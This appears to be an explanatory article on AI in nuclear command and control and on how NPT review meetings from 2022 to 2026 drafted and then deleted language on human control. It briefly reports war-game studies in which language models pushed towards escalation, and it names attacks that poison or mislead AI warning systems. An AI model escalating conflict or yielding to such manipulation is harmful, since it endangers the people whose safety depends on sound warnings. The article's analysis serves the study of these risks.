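# AI in nuclear command and control and the Non-Proliferation Treaty review process

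## The treaty's review process and AI in nuclear command and control

The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) limits the spread of nuclear weapons. It took effect in 1970 and has 191 parties, who normally meet every five years in a Review Conference. They disagree about whether these conferences should set expectations for the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in nuclear command and control. This term covers the people, procedures, sensors, computers and communications a state uses to detect an attack and to order, carry out or prevent nuclear use. Supporters of setting expectations want the states with nuclear weapons to promise in writing that people will decide whether to use them. Those states differ over how much the promise should cover, and some states without nuclear weapons fear that efforts to make the arsenals safer will replace efforts to eliminate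 them.

The 2026 Review Conference, held in New York from 27 April to 22 May, drafted a paragraph on human control and AI for its outcome document. Negotiators strengthened parts of the paragraph, narrowed others and then deleted it.

### The bargain and how parties review it

The NPT recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept international inspection of their nuclear material. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology and a commitment under Article VI, in which every party undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

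The treaty does not cover command and control or software. The closest basis for a text on AI is in Article VI and the preamble, which refers to the need to make every effort to avert nuclear war.

Article VIII.3 of the treaty provides for the reviews. Under the draft rules of procedure reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the reviews are to make sure that parties are realising the purposes of the preamble and the provisions of the treaty. Three Main Committees divide the work. The first covers disarmament and security assurances, the second covers inspections and nuclear-weapon-free zones, and the third covers peaceful uses. A Preparatory Committee meets beforehand to settle the agenda and rules and, if it can, to agree recommendations. It met in 2023, 2024 and 2025 and agreed nothing of substance. The James Martin Center notes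 that in 2023 Russia and Iran objected even to the chair's factual summary, which was left out of the official documents.

The rules allow a vote if all efforts at consensus fail. The president waits 48 hours, after which a decision needs a two-thirds majority of those voting, including a majority of the states taking part. In practice, parties do not adopt outcome documents this way, because a disarmament commitment would mean little if the nuclear-weapon states had voted against it. Consensus means that no delegation formally objects, so any one of them can block the whole document, as Russia alone did in 2022. A disputed paragraph therefore puts the rest of the text at risk, and dropping it is often the easiest way to preserve consensus.

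In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control by 118 votes to 9. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it, and any one of them could have blocked the same text at a Review Conference, which works by consensus.

An outcome document records political commitments but is not legally binding, and its influence depends on how later conferences use it. It does not go through the NPT's amendment process, which requires approval by a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Even then, an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. Under the 2026 agenda, the committees were to take into account the decisions of 1995, the final document of 2000 and the conclusions of 2010, when a conference last agreed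 on substance. A sentence on AI in an outcome document would have joined these texts as a standard for judging what governments do.

### From warning to launch

Nuclear-armed states do not all define command and control the same way. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found that the US definition covers everything from situational awareness to force management, while the Chinese one refers mainly to software and applications. Still, any state that wants to respond to an attack must go through roughly the same steps. Computers have long helped with these steps. Automation and AI have been part of nuclear operations for decades, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control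 & Communications* (2025). The new element is machine learning, in which a system derives its rules from data.

Early warning is the part of nuclear command and control where the evidence of actual AI use is best. Satellites look for the heat of rocket engines, and radars follow the missiles in flight. AI can search this data faster than people can and pick out a launch from the background. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) reported a shared view at its workshops that AI is already in parts of nuclear command and control, mainly early warning and signals processing. China is building a layered network of radars and warning satellites, but Su and colleagues found no direct public link between AI and that effort.

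Officers must then assess whether the sensors have detected an attack, how large it is, who launched it, and whether the warheads are nuclear. AI could combine tracks from several sensors and estimate where the missiles are heading. The time available for this assessment varies greatly. After India fired BrahMos cruise missiles at Pakistan in May 2025, an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. It is not publicly known how much of this judgement any government leaves to software.

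*Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, SIPRI, 2025) divides the decision-support systems that could advise a leader into those that organise information, those that predict events and those that recommend a course of action. The United States has been the most open about its plans for AI in nuclear command and control. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, testified that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" (quoted in Saalman, *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, 2026). He also spoke of bridging "the gap toward adopting" AI in the nuclear architecture, which suggests that much of the work still lay ahead.

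In the United States, the president alone decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and SIPRI puts France and Russia in the same group. China may require a collective body to decide. In India, only a political council chaired by the prime minister can authorise use. An AI system could in principle make this decision too, but a requirement for a "human in the loop" would rule that out. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026) gives the Pentagon's 2012 definition, under which a human is in the loop if the weapon cannot engage a target without an operator's selection and authorisation. A human "on the loop" can only step in to stop an action that the machine has begun. All five nuclear-weapon states have affirmed some version of human control. The commander of Russia's missile forces was less firm in 2024, calling it "currently impractical"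 to replace a human in the decision because the technology was not yet fully worked out.

Transmission means getting the order to submarines, bombers and missile crews, perhaps despite jamming or after the first explosions. AI could find working routes through a damaged network and diagnose faults. Saalman lists US Air Force nuclear communications equipment among the systems that may already use AI for diagnostics.

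Execution is the launch and the flight to the target. AI can help guide a weapon and evade defences. Saalman connects such functions with China's DF-26 missile and hypersonic glide vehicles. Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. In October 2025, Su and colleagues wrote that no autonomous nuclear weapon system was thought to be in operation yet.

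### What AI could make worse, and better

A warning system can report an attack that is not happening or miss one that is. Su and colleagues think that greater reliance on AI may increase both risks, and that the fear of missing a stealthy strike pushes states towards still more automation. Machine learning needs examples, and there have been very few nuclear crises to learn from. Its outputs can also be hard to explain, so an officer may get no usable explanation of why the system has classified something as an attack.

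Language models, which can give advice in plain prose, raise separate problems. Su and colleagues cite several studies and war games in which such models pushed towards escalation, including simulations that Rivera and colleagues published in 2024. The models in those simulations are now several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to how current systems would behave, but they are a reason to test them.

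People may also accept a machine's output without checking it, which researchers call automation bias. SIPRI's Chernavskikh and Palayer judge that AI advice affects nuclear risk more by weakening the conditions in which human judgement counts than by "removing humans from the process entirely". Someone who understands how a system works may still have no time to check it. Daryl Kimball, in Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), adds that commanders under pressure may receive machine-generated lists of options that leave out the more creative ones.

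The evidence on whether people defer to AI is mixed. In a tabletop exercise for the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, players trusted human sources more than machine ones and tended to discount the AI tools' output. This counts against the idea that people defer automatically, but it is weaker evidence about officers who have worked for years with a system that is nearly always right. Distrust can also be harmful if the warning is true.

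A claimed benefit of AI is that faster detection could give a leader more time to think. But if both sides' conventional forces also act at machine speed, the crisis may move fast enough to cancel out that gain. The danger is greatest where countries can launch missiles within minutes of a warning, as Russia and the United States can. SIPRI contrasts them with China and India, which typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, although US officials say that China may be moving towards launch on warning.

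Cyber interference could corrupt any of this. Chernavskikh and Palayer, drawing on works including Ioana Puscas's 2023 study for UNIDIR, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, describe three kinds of attack on AI systems: making a model misread a threat, extracting sensitive data from it, or disabling it at the critical moment. Poisoned training data would be especially hard to notice in a system that nobody can fully explain. The problem is older than the current wave of AI. UNIDIR's running list of its studies, *Nuclear weapons risk reduction* (2026), includes a 2021 paper by Wilfred Wan, Andraz Kastelic and Eleanor Krabill on how the digitalisation of nuclear systems could expose them to cyber operations more often.

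AI used outside the nuclear system can also raise nuclear risk, and a promise about who orders a nuclear launch does not address that risk. Better sensors and autonomous weapons could help a state find and destroy mobile missiles, submarines or command posts with conventional arms. A government that doubts its nuclear weapons would survive an attack has a reason to use them early. Chernavskikh and Palayer expect large and varied arsenals to stay fairly secure in the near term and smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, to become more exposed. Some systems also serve both conventional and nuclear purposes. US early-warning satellites, for example, watch for both kinds of attack, so an opponent who disables one to win a conventional battle may seem to be preparing a nuclear strike.

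There is also a serious case for using AI. A 2018 Tsinghua University study that Saalman describes argued that better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information when rivals cannot guess each other's intentions. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, an older study from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), rated AI for communications and decision support as relatively low in risk and likely to be stabilising, but called for more technical research. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, an essay on former US official Christopher Ford's website, New Paradigms Forum, argues that AI advice should be compared with the advice a president gets today in the first minutes of an attack warning, which may not be very good.

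Presenters at the FAS workshops worried less about AI outputs that people have time to check than about outputs that are used for rapid decisions and that nobody can check.

### A false warning and a human decision

In a hypothetical case that crosses that line, a state keeps missiles ready to launch on warning. Its AI system combines satellite and radar data and reports forty incoming missiles with 99 per cent confidence. The officers on duty cannot see how it reached that figure. By the time they reach the leader, six minutes remain.

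The 99 per cent figure alone does not show how likely an alarm is to be real. Suppose it means that the system would catch 99 of every 100 real attacks, and that the system also raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of a real attack on an ordinary day is one in a million, a million such days would produce about one true alarm and a hundred false ones, so an alarm would have roughly a 1 per cent chance of being real. In a grave crisis, with a daily chance of one in a thousand, a million days would produce 990 true alarms and still about a hundred false ones. An alarm would then have about a 91 per cent chance of being real. These numbers are invented, but a leader's assessment of any warning of a rare event depends heavily on how likely the leader thought the event was before the alarm. If AI summaries of intelligence have already persuaded the leader that war is near, the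 leader's judgement is not an independent check on the machines.

The leader weighs the report, decides and gives the order. Crews carry it out. The warning was false.

The state has not broken a rule requiring a human to decide, because a person, not a machine, made the decision with full legal authority. The rule covers authorisation, but the failure was in the information behind the decision.

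The nearest real case is the Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983. According to *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, by Nazir and Imtiaz, the warning system reported five US missiles at its highest level of confidence, and protocol required Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov to report this up the chain at once. Petrov judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on as an attack. His job was to assess warnings, and he had no authority to launch anything. People often cite the episode in favour of keeping a human in the loop, but a state could automate Petrov's job entirely and still keep a promise that only its leader decides on nuclear use.

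The scope of a commitment to "human control" matters more than its use of the phrase. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The 2022 pledge by the United States, the United Kingdom and France is broader, covering all actions "critical to informing and executing" such decisions. These could include judging whether an early-warning alert is real, as Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. That depends on what counts as critical, which Su and colleagues found states had not yet specified. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association still found no agreed definitions, and no active talks among the major nuclear-armed states on how to apply the principle.

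## From the 2022 pledge on human control to the 2025 preparatory meeting

### The Stockholm Initiative's proposals

Before the United States, the United Kingdom and France made their pledge in 2022, the Stockholm Initiative was already pressing NPT parties to do more about the risk of nuclear use. This group of states without nuclear weapons, formed in 2019, proposes interim steps on disarmament. Twenty states, including Germany, Japan and Sweden, backed its paper *A Nuclear Risk Reduction Package* (2021). When the pandemic-delayed Review Conference met in August 2022, 31 states supported a revised version, *A nuclear risk reduction package* (2022).

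The revised package combined a political declaration with commitments, mostly for the nuclear-weapon states, and a follow-up process. Its sponsors wanted the five nuclear-weapon states to work on keeping new technologies from creating nuclear risks or worsening existing ones. The sponsors named cyber tools, artificial intelligence, machine learning and new delivery systems, and added that some technologies might lower the risks. They also wanted more research on how AI could affect nuclear risk, but they did not ask anyone to promise human control.

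The sponsors' plan for follow-up was more ambitious. Risk reduction would have become a standing item at NPT meetings. Facilitators from states with and without nuclear weapons would have led talks between sessions and reported to each Preparatory Committee. The sponsors also suggested a UN expert group or working group. AI would have been one of many subjects, but it would have come up regularly.

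### What the three governments promised

France, the United Kingdom and the United States made their pledge in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper dated 29 July, three days before the conference opened. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The pledge was the seventh of nine risk-reduction measures listed in the paper, which does not mention AI.

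The word "informing" extends the pledge to the warnings and analysis that reach a leader before the decision, and "executing" extends it to the steps afterwards, when officers pass on the order and crews launch the weapons. Read plainly, the pledge rules out both a system that retaliates by itself and one that launches fully automatically once a leader approves.

The promise is weaker on how much people must do. An officer who has ten seconds to confirm an AI alert is involved in assessing it but hardly controls the result. The three governments did not explain the difference between "control" and "involvement". They also described the promise as "consistent with long-standing policy", so they probably expected to keep it without changing any existing system.

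The three governments offered no inspections and no reports on how they apply the pledge, so nobody outside them can check whether they are keeping it. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, since a full account of where people intervene in a warning system would help an adversary attack it. But because "critical" has no agreed meaning, a state could automate much of its warning analysis, decide that the automated steps were not critical, and truthfully say it had kept the pledge as it understood it.

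The pledge was unilateral, but the three governments introduced their list by saying they were ready to work with others on elements of risk reduction that the Review Conference could endorse. They were therefore proposing human control as language for all parties. However, the paper's first paragraph condemned Russia's war against Ukraine and Russia's "reckless nuclear actions", which gave Russia little reason to adopt the principles that followed.

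### The 2022 draft final document

Conference president Gustavo Zlauvinen of Argentina put a final text to the parties on 26 August, the last day. In a substantial passage on risk reduction, the NPT Review Conference's *Working paper of the President on the Final Document* (2022) would have committed the nuclear-weapon states to more regular dialogue, among themselves and with other states, on their doctrines and arsenals and on "the potential implications of emerging technologies". Their risk-reduction commitments contained no other reference to new technology and did not mention AI or human control.

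Several other items from the three-state list did have counterparts in the draft. Under it, the nuclear-weapon states would have continued their practice of not targeting other countries and set up communication lines that could survive a crisis. They would also have kept their weapons at the lowest possible alert levels and developed procedures that give leaders more time to decide. The last two measures are directly relevant to the danger of a false warning, whether from a person or a machine.

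The draft also included a commitment for all parties to take part in confidence-building measures, worded almost exactly as in the Stockholm Initiative's package. It did not create the standing item on risk reduction that the group wanted, but it set aside time at later meetings to discuss national reports and called on the nuclear-weapon states to report on their risk-reduction commitments. If the parties had adopted the draft, those states would have had to answer questions about emerging technologies from 2023 onwards, but not to limit their use of them.

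The draft also described risk reduction as "neither a substitute nor a prerequisite for nuclear disarmament". This was meant to reassure states that feared the nuclear-weapon states would offer safer arsenals instead of smaller ones. Later papers repeated the wording.

Russia blocked the document over Ukraine, not over AI. Its delegate told the closing session that Russia wanted to amend, not delete, five paragraphs with a political dimension, but he did not identify them. The United Nations' *Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference Ends without Adopting Substantive Outcome Document* notes that five paragraphs of the draft concerned the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which Russian forces had seized. The Arms Control Association's *State Parties Fail to Achieve Consensus at The NPT Review Conference* (2022) singles out paragraph 34, in which the parties would have expressed "grave concern"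 about military activity at or near Ukrainian nuclear plants and about Ukraine's loss of control over them.

Russia was the only state to oppose the text openly, although its delegate said other states were also dissatisfied. Egypt, speaking for a group of states that press for faster disarmament, said the group would have joined the consensus reluctantly. Cuba and the Holy See criticised the draft's weak disarmament commitments. The UN's account of the session records no complaint about emerging technologies. A sentence on AI would probably have failed with the rest of the document, even if no state had objected to it.

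### The preparatory sessions of 2023 and 2024

The parties agreed to hold their next review conference in 2026, after three sessions of the Preparatory Committee. They did not expect the first two sessions to produce recommendations. Under an arrangement from 2000, the parties use the third session to review the earlier ones and try to agree on recommendations for the conference.

The first session met in Vienna in 2023. *Working papers submitted to the 2023 NPT Preparatory Committee*, a list kept by the disarmament advocacy group Reaching Critical Will, includes no titles that refer to AI or emerging technology. Two papers dealt with nuclear risk in general, one from Austria and ten other states and the other from China. A Chinese delegate later recalled that China had used its paper to urge another party to stop deploying a global missile-defence system. To China, then, nuclear risk included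 the weapons and defences that other countries build, as well as the accidents and misunderstandings that Western governments usually stressed.

Besides the dispute with Russia and Iran over the chair's summary, the parties failed to agree on changes to the review process, which a special working group had discussed in July 2023. Delegates therefore had no agreed text on which to base discussion of AI when the second session opened in Geneva in July 2024.

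The Stockholm Initiative raised the issue again there in *Stepping up efforts* (2024), which asked all states to hold a structured dialogue on how AI and other disruptive technologies, along with activity in cyberspace and outer space, affect nuclear risk. Its members also wanted to discuss how new technologies could reduce that risk. This was a modest request, with no mention of specific systems and no proposed limits. The paper also covered older subjects, including arms control talks between Russia and the United States, and promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none.

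Akan Rakhmetullin of Kazakhstan chaired the session and wrote its summary. The NPT Preparatory Committee's *Chair's summary* (2024) reports that "some States parties" supported more work by the nuclear-weapon states to stop technologies such as AI and offensive cyber tools from multiplying nuclear risks. This sentence is in the part on disarmament, which does not mention human control.

Rakhmetullin used "States parties", "many", "some" and "one" to indicate how much support a view had, so the word "some" in the AI sentence mattered. Delegates disputed these labels on the last day. The NPT Preparatory Committee's *Summary record of the 16th meeting* (2024) records China's complaint that it was very hard to get such numbers right. Austria's delegate said that points credited to "some States" in a paragraph on the nuclear ban treaty had come from only one. The AI sentence is therefore evidence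 that several delegations raised the issue, but poor evidence of how many.

No one objected to that sentence. Brazil, Egypt, Ireland and others complained that the chair had weakened the disarmament section when he revised his first draft. Iran rejected a paragraph about its nuclear programme. Russia wanted to delete a paragraph on the physical security of nuclear installations, while Ukraine wanted to strengthen it. Several delegations protested against a new passage questioning the value of the nuclear ban treaty.

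The timetable made agreement even harder. Rakhmetullin circulated his first draft on the evening of 31 July, and the conference building was closed the next day. The parties received the revised version on the morning of 2 August and debated it in a formal meeting for the first time a few hours later. Rakhmetullin concluded that it could not win consensus and issued a summary on his own authority, stating that it was not agreed language.

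Ireland and New Zealand also rejected any attempt to distinguish "responsible" from "irresponsible" nuclear threats. They were objecting to a paragraph on nuclear rhetoric, not human control, but the objection bears on the 2022 pledge because the three-state paper used the language of responsibility in its title. States that consider all nuclear threats unacceptable may support human control but still resist a text that presents it as a sign of responsible nuclear possession.

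### What states asked for in 2025

AI got its fullest treatment at the third session, held in New York from 28 April to 9 May 2025. The 14 members of the Stockholm Initiative submitted *Navigating the potential impact of emerging technologies on nuclear disarmament, arms control* (2025), the only one of the 42 papers in Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee* with emerging technologies in its title. In it, they warned that AI could contribute to misinterpretation through design flaws, biased data or algorithms, misuse, or unexpected interactions with a conflict. They also described benefits, such as using AI to search satellite data for treaty violations and to help international inspectors.

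Their recommendations on nuclear command and control went well beyond dialogue:

- The nuclear-weapon states should commit, or recommit, to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.
- They should work towards a common understanding of how emerging technologies affect their command systems and decision-making, through their regular talks as a group of five and with other states.
- They should promise not to attack or interfere with one another's nuclear command and control.
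- States that had not yet done so should commission independent reviews of the safety, security and reliability of their nuclear weapons and related systems.
- All parties, and the nuclear-weapon states in particular, should report regularly on what they are doing to reduce the risks.

The independent reviews may be the most practical of these ideas. A government can examine its own warning systems without first agreeing with its rivals on a definition of human control, and it can keep the findings secret. But other states would have to take its word for the result.

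The Stockholm Initiative was inconsistent about the scope of human control. In its discussion of risks, it favoured a joint commitment covering decisions that "could lead to" nuclear use, and it wanted people to decide on the deployment of nuclear weapons as well as their use. Its formal recommendation covered only decisions to use them. The Initiative welcomed the broader 2022 pledge in the same paragraph but did not ask China and Russia to match it. The narrower recommendation was closer to what China had already accepted, but it did not cover the information used to make the decision.

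A second paper had more powerful sponsors and less to do with AI. France, the United Kingdom and the United States joined 14 other states in submitting *Reducing the risk of nuclear conflict* (2025). Its sponsors also included nine members of the Stockholm Initiative, as well as Brazil and Ireland. They wanted the Review Conference to agree on concrete measures, including more time for decisions and better crisis communications. On potentially disruptive new technologies, they proposed only a better understanding of the "vulnerabilities and opportunities". They did not mention AI or human control, even though three of them had made the 2022 pledge.

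The paper thus gained wide support by being less detailed, much as the 2022 draft had. Three nuclear-weapon states and several strong advocates of disarmament did agree on a list of risk-reduction measures, but neither China nor Russia sponsored the paper.

The parties came close to agreeing on a package to improve the review process. According to *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025), disputes among some of the nuclear-armed parties, including China, ended that effort on the final day. The impasse also ended work on the draft recommendations for the Review Conference that the session's chair, Harold Agyeman of Ghana, had circulated. The account, based partly on diplomatic sources, lists arguments over Ukraine, China's nuclear build-up, and US and Russian weapons stationed in Europe, but none over AI.

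Reaching Critical Will's *NPT Preparatory Committee concludes without adopting recommendations* (2026), which covers the 2025 session, blamed the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies for refusing to disarm. The meeting did settle the dates and venue of the Review Conference and chose Vietnam to preside. Delegates would arrive in New York with several proposals on AI but no agreed text.

### What the five states had declared by the 2026 conference

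The five nuclear-weapon states' endorsements of human control differ in scope. The table compares the main statements quoted by the Arms Control Association.

| State | Statement | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 2022 joint paper; national report for the 2026 conference | Informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| United Kingdom | 2022 defence AI strategy; 2022 joint paper | Political control of the weapons; informing and executing decisions on their use |
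| France | 2022 joint paper, noted in its report for the 2026 conference | Informing and executing decisions on nuclear use |
| China | 2024 statement with the United States; 2025 white paper | The decision to use nuclear weapons; "all relevant weapons systems" |
| Russia | National report for the 2026 conference | A "decisive role" for human involvement and judgement in the nuclear field |

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need" for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is China's clearest commitment on the subject, but it does not cover the analysis behind that decision or the steps that carry it out. The two presidents also discussed the need to consider the risks of military AI carefully, but they did not promise any particular action or set up a means of verification. The statement's value is mostly political, since it put China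 and the United States on record behind the same minimum when they agreed on little else about nuclear weapons.

In a white paper published a year later, China wrote that people should take "the ultimate responsibility" and that all relevant weapons systems should be under human control to prevent unauthorised actions. This position covers more weapons than the statement with Biden. But preventing unauthorised actions would not stop a leader from ordering a launch in response to a false warning.

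China's main priority in the NPT was no first use rather than human control. *Declared Nuclear Policies by NPT NWSs* (2026), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reprints China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first "at any time and under any circumstances". China also promises never to use them against states that have none. At the 2024 session it submitted a separate paper on no first use, and many parties called on the nuclear-weapon states to adopt such policies. Others pointed out that nobody can verify them, which is equally true of promises of human control.

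A no-first-use pledge would reduce some of the danger from AI. If rivals believed the promise, they would have less reason to fear a surprise attack and to read an ambiguous signal as the start of one. A false warning would still be dangerous, because a leader who believed that enemy missiles were already in the air would regard a launch as retaliation and could order it without knowingly breaking the promise.

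In its report for the 2026 conference, Russia stated that human involvement and judgement play a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons, under strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders. This declaration is broad enough that it could cover early warning, but it is hard to apply because a "decisive role" leaves room for a great deal of automation in everything Russia does not regard as decisive.

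Russia had also resisted attempts to make such promises more precise. In comments to the United Nations in December 2024, it accepted human control as an important constraint on weapons with AI, but opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "explainability" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them. The objection is fair, and it also applies to the 2022 pledge. But states would need terms of this kind to set out how an officer should check an AI warning, and leaving them out of agreements would not make them clearer.

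The Trump administration has kept the central US commitment. In its national report for the 2026 conference, it promised to retain a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use. The Biden administration's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 used similar wording, but covered "all actions critical to" informing and executing those decisions. Dropping that phrase could make the promise broader, since officials could no longer exclude an action by calling it non-critical. It could also make it less clear which steps need a person.

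The Arms Control Association lists no similar statement by Trump and Xi. The Trump administration opposed the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command and control, as did the other two governments that made the 2022 pledge.

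## How the AI paragraph was written and deleted at the 2026 Review Conference

### What states asked for at the opening

The joint working papers gave the conference president little material for an AI paragraph. Twelve states without nuclear weapons, including Australia, Germany, Japan and Mexico, submitted the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's *Recommendations for consideration by the 2026 Review Conference of the Parties* (2026, WP.32). They wanted the nuclear-weapon states to agree on tangible measures to reduce nuclear risk and to report on them in 2028. Their eleven subjects for further work included "minimizing vulnerabilities related to potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities", but they did not name AI or ask for human control.

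This is a little surprising, because Mexico had led the General Assembly's 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. But the Initiative also includes five NATO members, and the whole group may have found a vague phrase easier to accept. Some of its other proposals, such as lower alert levels and less entanglement between nuclear and conventional weapons, would still have reduced the danger of a false warning.

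A separate joint paper, WP.12, dealt with reducing the risk of nuclear conflict. France, the United Kingdom, the United States and 14 other states had submitted a list of measures on the same subject in 2025, without mentioning AI.

Several states raised the use of AI in nuclear command and control in their opening speeches, but the topic was not prominent, according to the Arms Control Association's *The 11th NPT RevCon*. Support grew once delegations turned to specific wording. *The NPT's Ownership Crisis*, a commentary by Sethi and Samudra (2026) for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, lists the Non-Aligned Movement, Indonesia, Mexico, Switzerland and South Korea among those that endorsed some version of a sentence on human control. Cambodia stressed that no state can delegate the decision to use a nuclear weapon to an automated system. Support therefore extended well beyond the Western-leaning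 states that usually promote risk reduction.

### Five drafts in 16 days

Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, the conference president, released his first draft on 6 May, in the second week. Elbahtimy (2026) points out in *The Clock Ticks Down* that delegates in 2022 had waited until the final week for a comparable text. Viet called it a "zero draft" to signal that more versions would follow. It was 13 pages long and had 91 operative paragraphs, which set out what the conference decides or calls for.

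The table tracks the wording on human control, on AI, and on whether risk reduction can replace disarmament across the zero draft (NPT/CONF.2026/CRP.2) and its four revisions. Published accounts quote only parts of the early drafts, so the table uses "appears" where those accounts do not confirm the wording.

| Draft | Human control | AI and other new technology | Can risk reduction replace disarmament? |
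|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 6 May | Effective human control over nuclear weapons at all times | Measures against the risks of emerging technologies, with examples that include interference in command and control; no mention of AI | Appears to say no |
| Rev.1, 13 May | Appears to cover decisions to employ the weapons, not the weapons themselves | Names AI; appears to keep the examples | Appears to say no, more prominently |
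| Rev.2, 17 May | "Full and effective" human control; appears to cover the same decisions | Still seeks to reduce the risks of AI; appears to drop the examples and add benefits | Appears to say no |
| Rev.3, 21 May | None | "Discussions on risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" | Unclear |
| Rev.4, 22 May | None | Same phrase as Rev.3 | Unclear |

### From the weapons to the decision

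Many states liked the zero draft's sentence on human control, according to the Arms Control Association's *Crosswinds Swirl Around 11th NPT RevCon in Week Two* (2026). Several wanted it to also say that people must always keep effective control over decisions on nuclear use. Several also thought the draft did too little about AI in command and control.

In Rev.1, Viet responded to both requests. Paragraph 60 now referred to "emerging technologies, in particular artificial intelligence", wording that the Arms Control Association's *Into the Final Week* attributes to pressure from several states. The states had also asked him to add decisions to the text on human control, but he appears to have replaced weapons with decisions instead. He also appears to have added the word "involvement" and language welcoming the nuclear-weapon states' statements on the subject.

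The substitution would have mattered in practice. Human control over nuclear weapons "at all times" could cover how a state arms them, keeps them on alert and guides them after launch. Russia might have had to explain how Poseidon, its nuclear-armed underwater drone, meets that standard. A state can more easily claim human control over the decision to employ a weapon, because it only needs to have a person choose to launch.

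Neither version of the paragraph clearly covered the warning that reaches the leader. The 2022 pledge by France, the United Kingdom and the United States covers it, because it extends to "informing" the leader's decision. Rev.1 appears to have taken the pledge's phrase "human control and involvement" but not its scope. The conference text would therefore have been a weaker commitment than the one these three governments had already made.

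States that wanted a stronger text had asked for the wording on decisions, so this narrowing was probably not a concession to the nuclear-weapon states. Viet also had a good reason to focus on the decision. China and the United States had jointly affirmed human control over it in 2024, which made it an obvious place to start if he was looking for something that all five nuclear-weapon states might accept.

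### What Rev.2 gained and lost

Viet circulated Rev.2 on the evening of Sunday 17 May. According to *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy, 2026), it called for the "full and effective maintenance at all times of human control". The word "full" was new and made the demand sound stricter, but governments would still have had to decide for themselves what full control required. Elbahtimy does not quote the next words, which would show whether people had to control the weapons or only the decisions.

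The second half of the paragraph appears to have become weaker. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that the zero draft gave two examples of risk: the overlap of conventional and strategic forces, and interference with communications or command and control. Rev.2 appears to have left both out. If so, Rev.1 was the only draft whose AI paragraph named both AI and command and control.

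The examples had given the parties specific measures to consider. States could agree, for instance, not to interfere with the early-warning satellites that watch for both conventional and nuclear attacks. The Stockholm Initiative had proposed in 2025 that the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to interfere with one another's command systems. Without the examples, a government could have satisfied a request for measures on AI with almost any activity, such as a seminar.

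Rev.2 also appears to have added the aim of making the most of emerging technologies for disarmament and non-proliferation. That aim would cover using AI to search satellite images for treaty violations, but not using it to speed up a launch decision. The later phrase "risks and benefits associated with emerging technologies" was not limited to disarmament and non-proliferation, so a nuclear-weapon state could have used those discussions to argue that AI improves its own warning system.

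### The deletion in Rev.3

On Monday 18 May, delegations began going through Rev.2 in public, one paragraph at a time. An automatic transcript from the United Nations (2026) shows that the afternoon session opened with paragraph 12, still in the preamble. The account in Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review, Vol. 21, No. 7* (2026) stops at paragraph 14, because some states asked on Tuesday for the meeting to be closed. Viet then moved the talks into private sessions, without a broadcast or observers, before the public reading had reached the AI paragraph.

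Two days later Viet issued Rev.3, which had 45 operative paragraphs instead of 93. It no longer called for human control or mentioned AI. Only the phrase about discussing emerging technologies remained, as one item in a list of risk-reduction topics. Rev.2 had sought measures to reduce the risks, but states could have satisfied this wording with discussion alone.

Rev.3 may also have addressed the call to different states. Earlier drafts appear to have asked all parties to discuss the subject. Elbahtimy found that the passage on risk reduction in Rev.3 called on the five nuclear-weapon states to "explore voluntary measures", and noted that no single set of measures suits everyone. If so, states without nuclear weapons would have had no clear part in discussions about AI.

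Rev.3 also dropped a request to keep nuclear weapons at the "lowest feasible levels of alert". For a leader facing a false alarm, that request could matter as much as the sentence on human control.

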